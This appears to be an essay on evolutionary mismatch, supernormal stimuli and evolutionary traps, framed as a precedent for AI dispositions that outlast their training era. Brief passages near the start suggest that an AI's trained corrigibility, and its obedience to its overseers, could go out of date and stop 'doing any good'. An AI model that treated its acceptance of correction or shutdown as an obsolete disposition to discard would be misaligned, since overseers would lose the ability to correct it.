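# Evolutionary mismatch as a precedent for AI dispositions that outlive their training era

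## What evolutionary mismatch is and how a claimed case is tested

Evolutionary mismatch occurs in biology when the environment changes so that an inherited trait no longer has the effect for which natural selection preserved it. The trait may be a colour, an organ or a disposition (a stable tendency to respond to certain inputs in a certain way). For example, pale moths that were hard to see against pale bark become conspicuous when pollution exposes the dark wood, although the moths have not changed. Physicians and psychologists use the idea to explain diseases and habits that seem to make no evolutionary sense. Writers on artificial intelligence cite it as a precedent for systems that people train in one period and keep using in another.

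Evolutionary mismatch raises the question of whether a disposition that suited the environment it formed in still deserves trust after that environment changes. A further question is whether human evolution is a fair guide to an AI that learns to serve and obey people in one century and is still in use several centuries later.

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, a program adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network in many small steps so that its outputs score better against some standard, such as predicting text correctly or satisfying human judges. The data, tasks and judgements used in training make up the system's training era. Deployment is the stage when people use the trained system, usually with its weights fixed until the developer trains it again. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, retraining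 and shutdown by the humans responsible for it. Developers want it because it would let them repair whatever else training got wrong. But corrigibility also comes from training, so it could go out of date like the system's other dispositions.

### Two definitions of mismatch

Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, define a mismatch as a bad consequence that follows when a trait that evolved in one environment occurs in a different one. "Bad" usually means a loss of fitness, roughly of survival and reproduction, but they extend it to welfare, so a hereditary disease of old age counts even if it hardly affects how many children people have. They exclude by stipulation cases where the trait turns out to be neutral or beneficial in the new environment.

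In *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, Cofnas (2016) responds to an earlier version of that paper and drops the requirement that mismatch be harmful. He counts any deviation in the environment that prevents a trait from producing its selected effect, or makes it worse at doing so. A trait's selected effect is what it did in the past that caused it to spread or persist. The heart's selected effect is pumping blood, and the thumping noise is incidental. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats. Where there are no cats, those mechanisms don't produce their selected effect, so the mice are mismatched even though they are better off without cats.

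People whose skin can tan, but who spend their days indoors or under clothing, burn when they suddenly go out in the sun. Lloyd and colleagues count this burn as a mismatch. Cofnas agrees that sunburn is bad but points out that houses and clothes may still be good overall, for both fitness and welfare. A term that covers only the harm is poorly suited to judging whether the change is good overall. This part of the disagreement is partly about wording, since researchers can ask that broader question in other terms.

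A more substantial difference is that Lloyd and colleagues do not require the trait ever to have been useful. Birds on remote islands, for example, often lose their fear of mammalian predators. Fearlessness may have been useful because it left the birds free for other activities, or it may have arisen through mutations that were not selected against, as blindness did in cave animals. Lloyd and colleagues call it mismatch in both cases when predators arrive and the birds die. Cofnas's definition excludes the second case because the trait never had a selected effect that it could lose. Each definition therefore covers cases that the other excludes. Cofnas's neutral definition is more convenient for a comparison with AI because it separates whether a disposition still does what it was formed to do from whether anyone suffers when it does not.

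Both definitions refer to an ancestral environment, which popular accounts tend to picture as the African savannah. Lloyd and colleagues insist on identifying that environment separately for each trait. Their oldest example is RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants and many microbes use to fix carbon. It arose when the atmosphere held almost no free oxygen, which reacts with it in ways that damage the organism. Organisms kept the enzyme and evolved other traits that limit the damage, which shows that a mismatch can become permanent. Their most recent example involves no genes. When Italy decentralised its government in the 1970s, the northern provinces, whose social organisation grew out of trade guilds of equals, governed themselves more efficiently than southern ones with a tradition of competing for the favour of superiors. The example draws on a study by the political scientist Robert Putnam,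 but Lloyd and colleagues were the ones who described it as mismatch. If that label fits, dispositions inherited without DNA can become mismatched within a thousand years.

### Four ways for a trait to fail

Cofnas sorts mismatches by where the old sequence breaks. In an underdevelopment-inducing mismatch, the trait never develops properly. For example, exposure to thalidomide in the womb stops arms and hands from forming, so the capacity to grasp doesn't develop either. In an ineffectiveness-inducing mismatch, the trait develops normally but fails to perform its function. The pale, speckled wings of England's peppered moths camouflaged them against lichen until nineteenth-century pollution killed the lichen.

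He also classes some learning as ineffectiveness. A hungry cat in the wild learns to hunt, while a housecat may learn that it gets a treat whenever it offers its owner a paw. This works for the housecat, because it gets fed. But the learning mechanism spread because it tied hunger to hunting, and in the housecat it no longer does.

The two remaining types matter most for dispositions and concern traits that track and respond to the surroundings. Misrepresentation is mismatch in which the organism misreads the new environment. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them along the earth's magnetic field. In northern species the pull is toward magnetic north, which in that hemisphere is also downward, away from the oxygen-rich water at the surface. The same bacterium would swim up if it were moved to the southern hemisphere. Its machinery would work as before, but the cue it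 relies on would now lead it to the wrong kind of water.

Animals that learn which cues to respond to can make the same mistake. A jackdaw reared by a human will court humans when it matures, though not the one who raised it. A mallard drake reared by greylag geese alongside mallard siblings keeps company with mallards but courts geese. It learned whom to keep company with from its siblings and whom to court from its foster mother, so only its courtship went wrong. Ethologists call this kind of learning imprinting when later experience cannot correct the result.

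In a misresponse, the animal reads the situation correctly, but its usual response no longer brings the usual result. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball in front of an oncoming car is right that it is in danger, but rolling up does not protect it. Cofnas again uses the example of the cat, whose hunting consists of stalking, pouncing, killing and eating, each with its own appetite. Since prey often escapes, a wild cat stalks far more often than it kills, and the strengths of the appetites reflect this. Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, described what happens when someone shuts a cat in a room and supplies mice that cannot escape. At first the cat completes the whole sequence. After several meals it kills without eating, then it catches mice and lets them go, and finally it only stalks them. The cat still recognizes the mice as prey, but its hunts fail far less often than they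 did in the conditions its appetites evolved for.

Other authors classify mismatches a little differently. *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, distinguishes between inputs whose quantity and intensity have changed and inputs that no longer have their old connection with fitness. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, distinguish cues that have become stronger or weaker, cues that something artificial has replaced, and normal responses that turn out badly. They put migrating thrushes that fly into glass in the last group. One could object that a thrush that does not register the pane has failed to represent what is in front of it, so the collision belongs with the misreadings. The answer depends on what the bird was tracking, which an observer cannot always tell.

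The distinction between a misreading and a misresponse still matters because the remedies differ. Better cues can repair a misreading, such as when an AI takes orders from an impostor. They don't help with a misresponse, such as when an AI correctly identifies the people it was trained to obey but keeps obeying them after obedience has stopped doing any good.

### Why selection produces creatures that act on proxies

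Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. An animal that calculated how each act would affect its inclusive fitness would avoid much of this mismatch, but no animal is known to do this. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, one of the founding texts of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote that "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Their reason, in a passage quoted at greater length in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot respond to an individual in a specific situation and tailor its behaviour to what that situation requires.

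Natural selection works slowly and without foresight. Over many generations, a gene that influences behaviour becomes more common if the organisms that carry it leave more descendants on average. The result is a mechanism that tended to help past organisms reproduce. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares such a mechanism to a toaster. The designer intended the toaster to make toast, but that intention stayed in the designer's mind, and the toaster will not reshape itself for someone who tries to push in a whole loaf. Organisms have no designer to hold such an intention, only mechanisms left by a history of ancestors who happened to reproduce. Yudkowsky's main example is the human taste for sugar.

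An animal cannot detect its inclusive fitness in time to act on it, because the effects appear only generations later and can be judged only against what would have happened otherwise. Selection therefore favours responses to a proxy, something easy to detect or want that went along with the selected effect in the ancestral environment. For example, mating with a sibling lowers fitness, but people cannot perceive shared genes. According to research that Cofnas reports, they instead rely on having lived with someone in childhood and, if they are the older sibling, on having seen their own mother care for that person as an infant. These cues suppress sexual attraction. Siblings who grow up apart often lack the aversion, and telling them they are related seems to do little to create it, while adoptive siblings who grew up together usually have it.

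Organisms can still behave flexibly. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on a psychiatrist's blog, explains that evolution fixed particular movements in simple animals, but in complicated ones it fixed drives such as hunger and left the animal to work out how to satisfy them. There is no gene for opening a refrigerator, but a hungry person works out how to do it and may be very good at it. This kind of intelligence makes a creature competent in surroundings its ancestors never met, and the creature uses that competence to satisfy the old drive.

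Executing adaptations and maximising fitness predict different behaviour once an organism learns that its expectations were false. A maximiser should change course when corrected, but people who know exactly how contraception works go on using it. Some critics think the contrast confuses two levels of explanation. On their view, organisms do maximise expected fitness, as a chess program maximises its chances of winning, and they do it by running adaptations. If an organism fails in a strange environment, its expectations were wrong, as a chess program's sometimes are. The two descriptions do predict much the same behaviour for animals in familiar surroundings, and biologists use the language of maximising to good effect there. But if "expected fitness" is stretched to cover the informed use of contraception, it becomes compatible with any behaviour and can no longer be used to make predictions.

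### How far genes lag behind

Selection continues after an environment changes, so a mismatch should shrink over time. *Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus, 2018) defines the phenomenon by the delay before this happens, during which alleles (variants of a gene) that used to be advantageous persist in an environment that no longer favours them. The length of the delay depends on quantities specified in a standard genetics model.

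Take a trait that varies continuously, such as body size or the strength of an appetite, and suppose that individuals near some optimum leave the most offspring. This is stabilising selection. If the optimum jumps, the population's average is suddenly in the wrong place. Individuals on the side of the new optimum now reproduce more than the rest, and the further off the average is, the greater their advantage. Their offspring inherit only part of that advantage, because only part of the variation between individuals is genetic. When fitness falls away from the optimum along a bell curve, the two effects combine into a simple rule:

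change in the average per generation = (G / Vs) × (optimum − average)

Here G is the heritable genetic variance of the trait, and Vs measures the width of selection. When Vs is large, even individuals far from the optimum lose little fitness. Each generation removes a fraction G/Vs of the remaining gap.

For illustration only, suppose the trait has a total variance of 1, with G = 0.5 and Vs = 20. Half the variation is then heritable, and an individual one standard deviation from the optimum loses between 2 and 3 per cent of its fitness. The gap shrinks by 2.5 per cent each generation. At thirty years per human generation, halving the gap takes about 27 generations, or roughly 800 years, and closing nine tenths of it takes about 91 generations, or some 2,700 years. With stronger selection (Vs = 5), the gap halves in under seven generations, or about 200 years.

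If the optimum keeps moving instead of jumping once, the average never reaches it and eventually trails it by a fixed distance. With the first set of values, that distance is how far the optimum moves in about forty generations. Industrial societies have changed diet, work and housing within ten generations, so on these assumptions there would have been time for only a small part of the genetic adjustment.

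The model assumes a steady supply of heritable variation, which is optimistic. If every member of a population carries the same allele, selection cannot change that trait until mutation or migration introduces another. Lloyd and colleagues add that selection is slow to remove harm that comes late in life, after most people have had their children. They also describe sea turtle hatchlings that crawl inland toward the lights of beach houses. Selection against this behaviour is very strong, but the population may still die out before it responds. Selection can at least narrow the gap between a living population's traits and its environment, whereas an AI that nobody retrains would have no such mechanism.

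### Three tests for a claimed case

Most conditions blamed on mismatch are human diseases, and it is easy to call something a disease of civilisation. In *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) set out three requirements for attributing a condition to mismatch. The condition must be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. An identifiable difference between the environments must account for it. Researchers must also show a molecular or physiological mechanism by which that difference produces the condition.

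Nobody can examine people from the Pleistocene, so testing the first requirement takes a substitute population. Lea and colleagues use present-day groups that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. They warn that these groups are not ancestral populations and that no human group has ever matched its surroundings perfectly. But like people through most of the human past, these groups eat little processed food, are very physically active and have little or no medical care.

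Heart disease meets the first two requirements well. Subsistence groups have very low rates of it, and their blood pressure and cholesterol rise little with age. Researchers also find effects on health as ways of life change within single industrialising societies, which is better evidence than a comparison between peoples who differ in many ways. One likely cause is physical activity, since adults in subsistence groups get five to ten times as much of it each day as adults in industrial countries. Activity keeps arteries elastic and reduces inflammation, and people in rich countries who are about as active as foragers have similarly low rates of heart disease. Diet and social conditions probably contribute as well.

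The mechanism in that account is physiological, which alone does not show that evolutionary history played a part. Lung cancer from cigarettes is more common where people smoke, has an identified cause and has a well-understood mechanism. But smoke would presumably injure lungs with almost any ancestry, so calling the disease a mismatch adds nothing to the explanation. A researcher who claims a mismatch needs evidence that evolutionary history contributed. At the genetic level, Lea and colleagues therefore require a stretch of DNA that shows signs of past selection, where a variant that was beneficial or harmless in the old environment raises the risk of disease in the new one.

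Lea and colleagues found only a handful of clear cases. One of the best involves the gene *APOL1*. Some of its variants protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Trypanosomes are widespread in Africa, so these variants are common in African populations and among African Americans. In the United States, where the parasites are no threat, carriers get no protection and have a higher risk of kidney disease. But Lea and colleagues report this risk only for African Americans and don't compare it with the risk for carriers in Africa, so *APOL1* is stronger evidence of a lost benefit than of a harm created by the new environment. Another candidate is a variant of *CREBRF* that is linked to obesity in Samoans.

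The list may be short because mismatch is hard to detect with current methods and data. Common diseases usually involve many genes of small effect. The largest genetic databases come from industrial countries, where nearly everyone eats processed food, so they offer little environmental contrast, and the groups that do offer a contrast are small. If everyone now carries an old allele, researchers have no variation by which to detect it. Mismatch does have some indirect support, since variants that now raise the risk of heart disease and autoimmune disease are more likely than other variants to show signs of past selection. But the list may also be short because mismatch explains less than its advocates expect, and Lea and colleagues themselves say that its reach across common diseases is still unclear.

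The evidence is weaker still for mental illness. Hoogland and Ploeger (2022), in *Two Different Mismatches*, review studies that link depression to lack of exercise, poor sleep, processed food and other features of modern life, but they acknowledge that depression may just as easily cause these habits as result from them. In one comparison of four groups of women, depression was rarest in rural Nigeria and most common in the urban United States, but cultures express depression differently, which makes such counts doubtful. Hoogland and Ploeger put more weight on randomised trials in which exercise, diet or treatment for sleep problems relieved depression. Those trials show that habits affect mood, but not that the effect exists because human ancestors lived differently.

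### The charge of story-telling

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "Untestability and Story Telling" among the standing objections to the field, which tries to explain human thought and behaviour by mechanisms that evolved in the distant past. Critics call these explanations just-so stories, after Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots and the like. The objection is serious because bones and tools reveal little about what people felt or how they treated strangers. A theorist who infers the ancestral problem from the modern trait, and then explains the trait by the problem, is also reasoning in a circle.

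Even deciding what counts as new can be arbitrary. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa has argued that general intelligence evolved to handle evolutionary novelty, and he classes vegetarianism and political liberalism as novel. Cofnas thinks the hypothesis about intelligence is at least coherent, but shows that one could easily class both practices as old. Food taboos occur in every human society, and liberalism might be an extension of the cooperation that prevailed among hunter-gatherers. If researchers can class the same practice as old or new to suit their argument, no evidence can count against the theory.

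Lloyd and colleagues reply that "just-so story" just means an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out untested. Information about the past is hard to get in all historical sciences, but some ancestral environments can still be examined, such as the ponds where aquatic insects breed, and comparisons between related species can date a trait whose origins left no fossil. Lloyd and colleagues treat confirmation as a matter of degree. A claim gains support as researchers specify the population, the trait, how it is inherited, and its effects on fitness in the old and new environments.

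That reply is sound, but a testable hypothesis is worth little until someone tests it. The three requirements of Lea and colleagues are useful because they rule out some claimed cases. A condition fails if it is just as common among foragers, or if its apparent increase comes from longer lives or better diagnosis. Yong and colleagues similarly exclude grief after a loss and anxiety under threat, because these are evolved systems working normally and their unpleasantness is not evidence of mismatch.

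Another of Kanazawa's proposals concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In experiments, about half of the players cooperate even when the game is anonymous and played only once. Kanazawa suggests that the human mind is not adapted to anonymous, one-time dealings because ancestral life had none. This may be true, but it is so far unconfirmed. The experiments alone do not compare an old environment with a new one or isolate a mechanism, and people who had simply learned to value decent behaviour would play the same way.

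Research on the Dutch famine near the end of the Second World War illustrates both more careful work and its limits. German forces cut off food for about seven months. Decades later, people who had been in the womb at the time had more diet-related disease than those born before or after. Hunger may simply have disrupted their development. Or a normal mechanism may have responded to scarcity before birth by preparing their metabolism for lifelong scarcity, which never came. Lloyd and colleagues favour the second explanation and note that research can decide between the two because they make different predictions. Biologists call this kind of mismatch, between early and later conditions within one lifetime, developmental. Experiments on rats and mice support the general idea that animals cope better when their early and adult surroundings match. In humans, Hoogland and Ploeger found mixed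 evidence, and several studies suggest instead that the effects of early and later hardship simply add up.

Those two bodies of evidence differ largely because of what experimenters are allowed to do. Researchers cannot ethically assign children to a famine. With other animals, the old environment often still exists alongside the new one, so a researcher can offer both and observe which the animal chooses.

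## Animals that prefer exaggerated signals to the real thing

In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his students gave nesting birds plaster eggs of various sizes, colours and markings to see which ones the birds preferred to sit on. Most birds chose eggs that were larger than their own, with stronger colours and bolder markings. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs dappled with grey preferred a bright blue dummy with black spots, although it was so big that they kept sliding off. Tinbergen called such an object a supernormal stimulus, meaning an exaggerated or artificial signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

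Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, extended the egg work in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he painted about two hundred dummy eggs with different patterns, made others that were square, giant or of glass, and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. He wanted to know how a gull recognises an egg and what makes it roll one back into the nest. A large set of dummies lets a researcher vary size, shape and pattern separately to find out which features the gull responds to, which a single exaggerated egg can't show.

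### Red patches and striped rods

Tinbergen's best-known experiments were on herring gulls. A parent has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half, and a hungry chick pecks at the patch until the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen showed young chicks cardboard heads whose bill patches varied in colour and position, and counted the pecks. Textbooks cite the result as proof that chicks prefer red.

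Tinbergen's original data show that the chicks in his first experiment pecked most at a black patch. He later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other. He adjusted the figures and, in later accounts, described an experiment he never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and that they later came to ten Cate.

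In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions with replicas of the old models. Red again failed to come first when they showed it more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had actually done. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks pecked most at red, and the ranking of the other models stayed the same. The extra showings had kept red from coming first because chicks lose interest in a model they see repeatedly. The results confirmed the preference for red, but the textbook version had relied for about sixty years on a correction that nobody had checked.

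Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that the object most effective at getting gull chicks to peck was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly resembled a gull. They did not test statistically whether it drew more pecks than a model of a gull's head. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did so in a closely related species, using incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. In one series of trials with 31 chicks, the rod drew 21.7 pecks in thirty seconds and a flat model of a parent's head drew 17.1. In another series, with 22 chicks, the figures were 20.9 and 10.4.

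Ross-Smith also added each of the rod's features separately to the ordinary head, and in a further series she built heads that had every feature except one. The table gives the average number of pecks in thirty seconds.

| Feature of the rod | Head with only this feature added | Head with all the features except this one |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red colour | 13.9 | 17.6 |
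| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Ordinary head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The stripes matter most and the red colour comes second. In the first series the effects add up, because the four separate gains over the ordinary head total about 11 pecks and the rod's gain was 10.5. In the second series, however, the ordinary head did almost as well as the rod, and the small difference may be chance. Ross-Smith suspects that a run of very attractive objects had made the chicks peck harder at everything. The supernormal effect is real in this species, but its size depends on what the chick has just seen.

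Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the patch looks like a long red streak. Ross-Smith made a model of that view, and it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the side view. The white stripes are also hard to explain this way, since these gulls have none on their bills. She considers resemblance to food a better explanation. Parents feed very young chicks soft prey such as ragworms, which are thin, reddish and segmented, and chicks offered a choice of food preferred items with those properties. In an earlier study of ring-billed gulls, chicks called to model heads but stayed nearly silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. But Ross-Smith could not rule out that the response is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

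If the food explanation is right, the rod triggers a disposition to seize worms, which uses the same pecking movement, rather than acting as an exaggerated parent. Counting pecks cannot distinguish these explanations, so even a well-replicated supernormal response may leave open which disposition the experimenter has triggered.

### Beetles on bottles

The best-known case outside the laboratory arose by accident. Male jewel beetles at Dongara in Western Australia fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males there land on discarded beer bottles and try to mate with them.

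The two men then set four bottles on open ground. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts that two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles were long dry and the males did not gather at the spout, so beer did not attract them. Rentz recalled in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles, and that the more attractive bottles had pieces of many beetles around them.

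Female beetles are golden brown, larger than the males, and dimpled all over. The bottles were brown and larger still, with a band of small glass bumps near the base. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour and the light reflected from the bumps attracted the males and triggered their sexual behaviour. The resemblance makes this a reasonable inference, but they did not compare brown bottles with green ones or bumpy glass with smooth, the way Ross-Smith compared the features of the rod.

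Gwynne and Rentz's test with four bottles showed that bottles attract male beetles and keep them there at the risk of their lives. That is enough for a mismatch, and in Cofnas's terms a misrepresentation, because the male responds to glass as if it were a female. Yong and colleagues describe the males as more attracted to bottles than to actual females, but the test offered no females for comparison, so it doesn't establish that preference or show that the bottle is strictly supernormal.

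### Preferences without an upper limit

One explanation for such errors is that they did not affect reproduction while the preference evolved, so selection could not remove them. Suppose all the females in a beetle population are between 35 and 45 millimetres long, and the longer ones are at least as good as mates. One male approaches brown, shiny objects and prefers the larger of any two. Another male's preference increases with length up to 45 millimetres and then declines. Both males choose the same females and leave the same number of offspring, so selection cannot favour the second male's more exact preference. If an upper limit requires extra nerve cells or slows the male down, selection may even favour the simpler preference. The two males behave differently only when they encounter something longer than 45 millimetres.

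The same thing happens if larger objects do occur but mistaking one for a female does a male little harm. Gwynne told Live Science that males can tolerate an occasional mating error because sperm takes few resources to produce, whereas reproduction takes much more from a female. On that view, selection keeps males eager to mate rather than accurate at recognizing females. The ants at Dongara made the error harmful, but bottles had not been there long enough for selection to respond.

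This account predicts that animals should have preferences for signals their own species has never produced, and several do. Male túngara frogs, which live in Central America, add a suffix to their mating call. Females of a related species prefer calls with the suffix, although their own males never make it. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males with crests attached by researchers, although no male of the species grows one. Hailman counted chicks' pecks at cardboard heads, as Tinbergen had done, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*. Adult laughing gulls have no patch on the bill, and the chicks pecked at the bill tip on models of their own species. They pecked at both the tip and the red patch on models of the American herring gull. Biologists call such a preference hidden because nothing in the animal's normal surroundings brings it out.

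Some of these preferences have a limit. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the striped rod from 1 to 12 millimetres, pecking peaked at about 3 to 4.5 millimetres and then declined. Chicks repeatedly encounter prey too thick to swallow, which may be why this preference has an upper bound, though her experiment did not test that. Exaggeration can also harm both the animal that sends a signal and the one that responds to it. Ross-Smith points out that a bill with white stripes might make chicks waste energy on pecking and distract them from food.

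Cuckoos are the standard example of an exaggerated signal that does lasting harm in nature. A young cuckoo's begging calls can sound like a whole brood, and reed warblers work harder to feed it. A playback experiment published in 2025, *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested whether the calls have the same effect on barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The researchers played the calls of cuckoos raised by swallows and of cuckoos raised by reed warblers, and expected the parents to bring more food. Neither kind of call had that effect. Male swallows fed their young less often when they heard either kind, and females did so only for the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers. The experiment does not show whether swallows have evolved some resistance or simply respond to different features of a call. It does show that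 how intense a signal sounds to humans, or how well it works on one species, is a poor guide to how another species will respond.

### Peak shift

A second mechanism arises from an individual animal's learning, so it doesn't require exaggerated signals to have been absent during the species' evolution. Suppose a bird gets food when it pecks at one shade of colour and nothing when it pecks at a neighbouring shade. When tested with new shades, the bird often responds most to one beyond the rewarded shade, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift.

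A simple model explains it as the difference between two learned tendencies. Put the signals on a numerical scale, with the rewarded signal at 10 and the unrewarded one at 8. Learning about 10 spreads to similar values, so the tendency to respond forms a bell curve of height 1 centred at 10. Learning about 8 creates a tendency to hold back, a bell curve of height 0.5 centred at 8. Give both curves a width (standard deviation) of 2. The net response to a signal x is then:

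response(x) = e^(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.5 × e^(−(x − 8)²/8)

At 10, the first curve is at its full height of 1 and the second subtracts 0.30, which leaves a response of 0.70. At 10.6, the first curve has fallen only to 0.96 and the second subtracts only 0.21, which leaves about 0.74. This is the peak, so the bird responds most strongly to a signal that has never brought it food. The response then falls to 0.72 at 11 and 0.54 at 12.

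The shift happens because a bell curve is nearly flat at its top. Just past 10, the first curve drops very little, while the second drops considerably. The shift is only noticeable if the two curves overlap. If the unrewarded signal were at 4 instead of 8, the peak would move only to about 10.03.

The model also predicts a limit to the preference for larger values. The bird should choose 11 over 10, but 10 over 12. A disposition with no upper bound would favour the larger value both times. Researchers can therefore distinguish the mechanisms by testing several values beyond the familiar range, whereas the result from a single exaggerated signal may fit both.

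Another possibility is that the animal learns a comparison, such as "choose the larger". *Variability in cognitive strategies in a numerical discrimination task* tested this with newly hatched domestic chicks, which learned to associate food with ten squares rather than five and then chose between ten and twenty. A chick that had learned the number should choose ten, while one that had learned the comparison should choose twenty. Because twenty was also new to the chicks, curiosity could lead to the same choice, so the researchers added an experiment to distinguish curiosity from a learned comparison.

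Research on peak shift began in the psychology laboratory, while research on supernormal responses began in the field study of instinct. Some biologists regard them as the same phenomenon, while Ross-Smith places them on a continuum from inborn to learned. The two can also work together. If a young bird learns to tell the sexes apart while imprinting on its parents, peak shift could make it prefer exaggerated versions of a parent's traits. Ten Cate and others have proposed this as a source of sexual ornaments in birds.

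### The extension to humans

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea to people in her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah and now respond to manufactured exaggerations. Her examples include sweet and fatty foods, and television, which supplies more laughter and smiling faces than ordinary company does. Yong and Kanazawa (2025) generalize the argument in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare*. They argue that people adopt a technology to meet a need, and over time it overstimulates some evolved dispositions and understimulates others. People then invent more technologies to deal with the consequences, and the cycle repeats. Applying similar reasoning to social status, Yong and colleagues propose that constant exposure to inflated signs of other people's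 success increases both real and perceived competition.

Supernormal responses occur in insects, fish, frogs and birds, and in sight, hearing and smell, so human perception is probably susceptible too. But that does not establish that any particular product works this way. Yong and Kanazawa offer a theoretical argument, and the paper by Yong and colleagues is a conceptual review. Neither work measures responses to television or status as Ross-Smith did for the rod, by testing the natural signal and versions that differed from it in one feature at a time.

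The more controlled human evidence concerns faces and bodies. Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza compared 776 painted and drawn portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and age, and found that the portraits had larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips. Costa and Corazza also asked 42 art students to draw themselves, once with a mirror and once from memory, and found the same exaggeration. Other researchers have found that people rate surgically enlarged breasts as more attractive than natural ones, and respond more strongly to waists that are narrower relative to the hips than the usual optimum. These studies measure specific features, so they are much better evidence than a general remark about modern entertainment, but they leave the origin of the preference uncertain. Artists learn conventions from other artists, and adults have seen thousands of retouched images before they rate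 one, so learning could account for much of the effect. Peak shift is itself a form of learning and would produce the same pattern.

The label "supernormal" is also easy to apply after the fact, because almost any popular product has more of something than its natural counterpart, and nobody uses the label for exaggerated products that fail to sell. The barn swallow experiment was valuable because the researchers named the signal and the expected response in advance, and the swallows did not respond as expected. A comparable test of the claim about status would show people the same acquaintances with different levels of apparent success, including levels higher than any found in a small community, and measure whether feelings of competition keep rising, level off or fall. Until someone runs such a test, Barrett's thesis remains a plausible hypothesis about many products that has been established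 for few of them.

### What normal behaviour leaves undetermined

*Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that even natural variation in the size of the red patch on a parent's bill strongly affects how hard chicks beg, so a biologist could learn a good deal about the patch by watching chicks with their parents. But no amount of watching would reveal that white stripes matter more than red, because no parent has white stripes on its bill.

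Extending a trend from the familiar range does not reliably predict how an animal will respond outside it. Chicks peck more at a 3-millimetre rod than at a 1-millimetre one, but less at a 12-millimetre rod than at the 3-millimetre one. With the beetles, an observer could have made the opposite mistake and failed to predict a response to an exaggerated signal. Generations of males reliably finding females would have looked like good evidence that males recognise females, but the same evidence fitted equally well with a liking for large, brown, shiny things.

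Many different dispositions could therefore produce the same behaviour in the original range but favour very different things outside it. The same difficulty arises with a reward model, a program that learns to score an AI's outputs in place of human judges, when an unusual input gets a higher score than any good answer would. Tests with unfamiliar inputs can rule out some of these dispositions, but only along the dimensions that testers think to vary. Tinbergen and Perdeck, for example, discovered how strongly chicks respond to stripes by showing them an object that looked nothing like a gull.

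## Animals misled by cues that used to be reliable, and how some recover

A cue that no longer indicates what it used to can mislead an animal, even if the cue isn't exaggerated. Cuban tree frogs, for example, attack glowing objects, a response that natural selection shaped before Christmas lights existed. National Geographic (2013) published a photograph of one trying to eat a bulb.

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines an evolutionary trap as a situation in which a formerly reliable cue leads an organism to make a choice that harms its survival or reproduction. The paper attributes these traps to sudden changes that people make to the environment. Biologists call the trap ecological when the choice is about where to live. In most traps, the cue makes a harmful option look like a good one.

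### Traps and places that are merely bad

Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, draw on a 2013 review by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih and require two findings to identify a trap. Animals must choose a harmful option at least as readily as a better one that is available, and those that choose it must survive or reproduce less well than those that don't. A trap is "severe" if animals prefer the worse option and "equal-preference" if they choose both equally readily. Animals that do badly in a changed environment are not in a trap if they have no better option, however many die.

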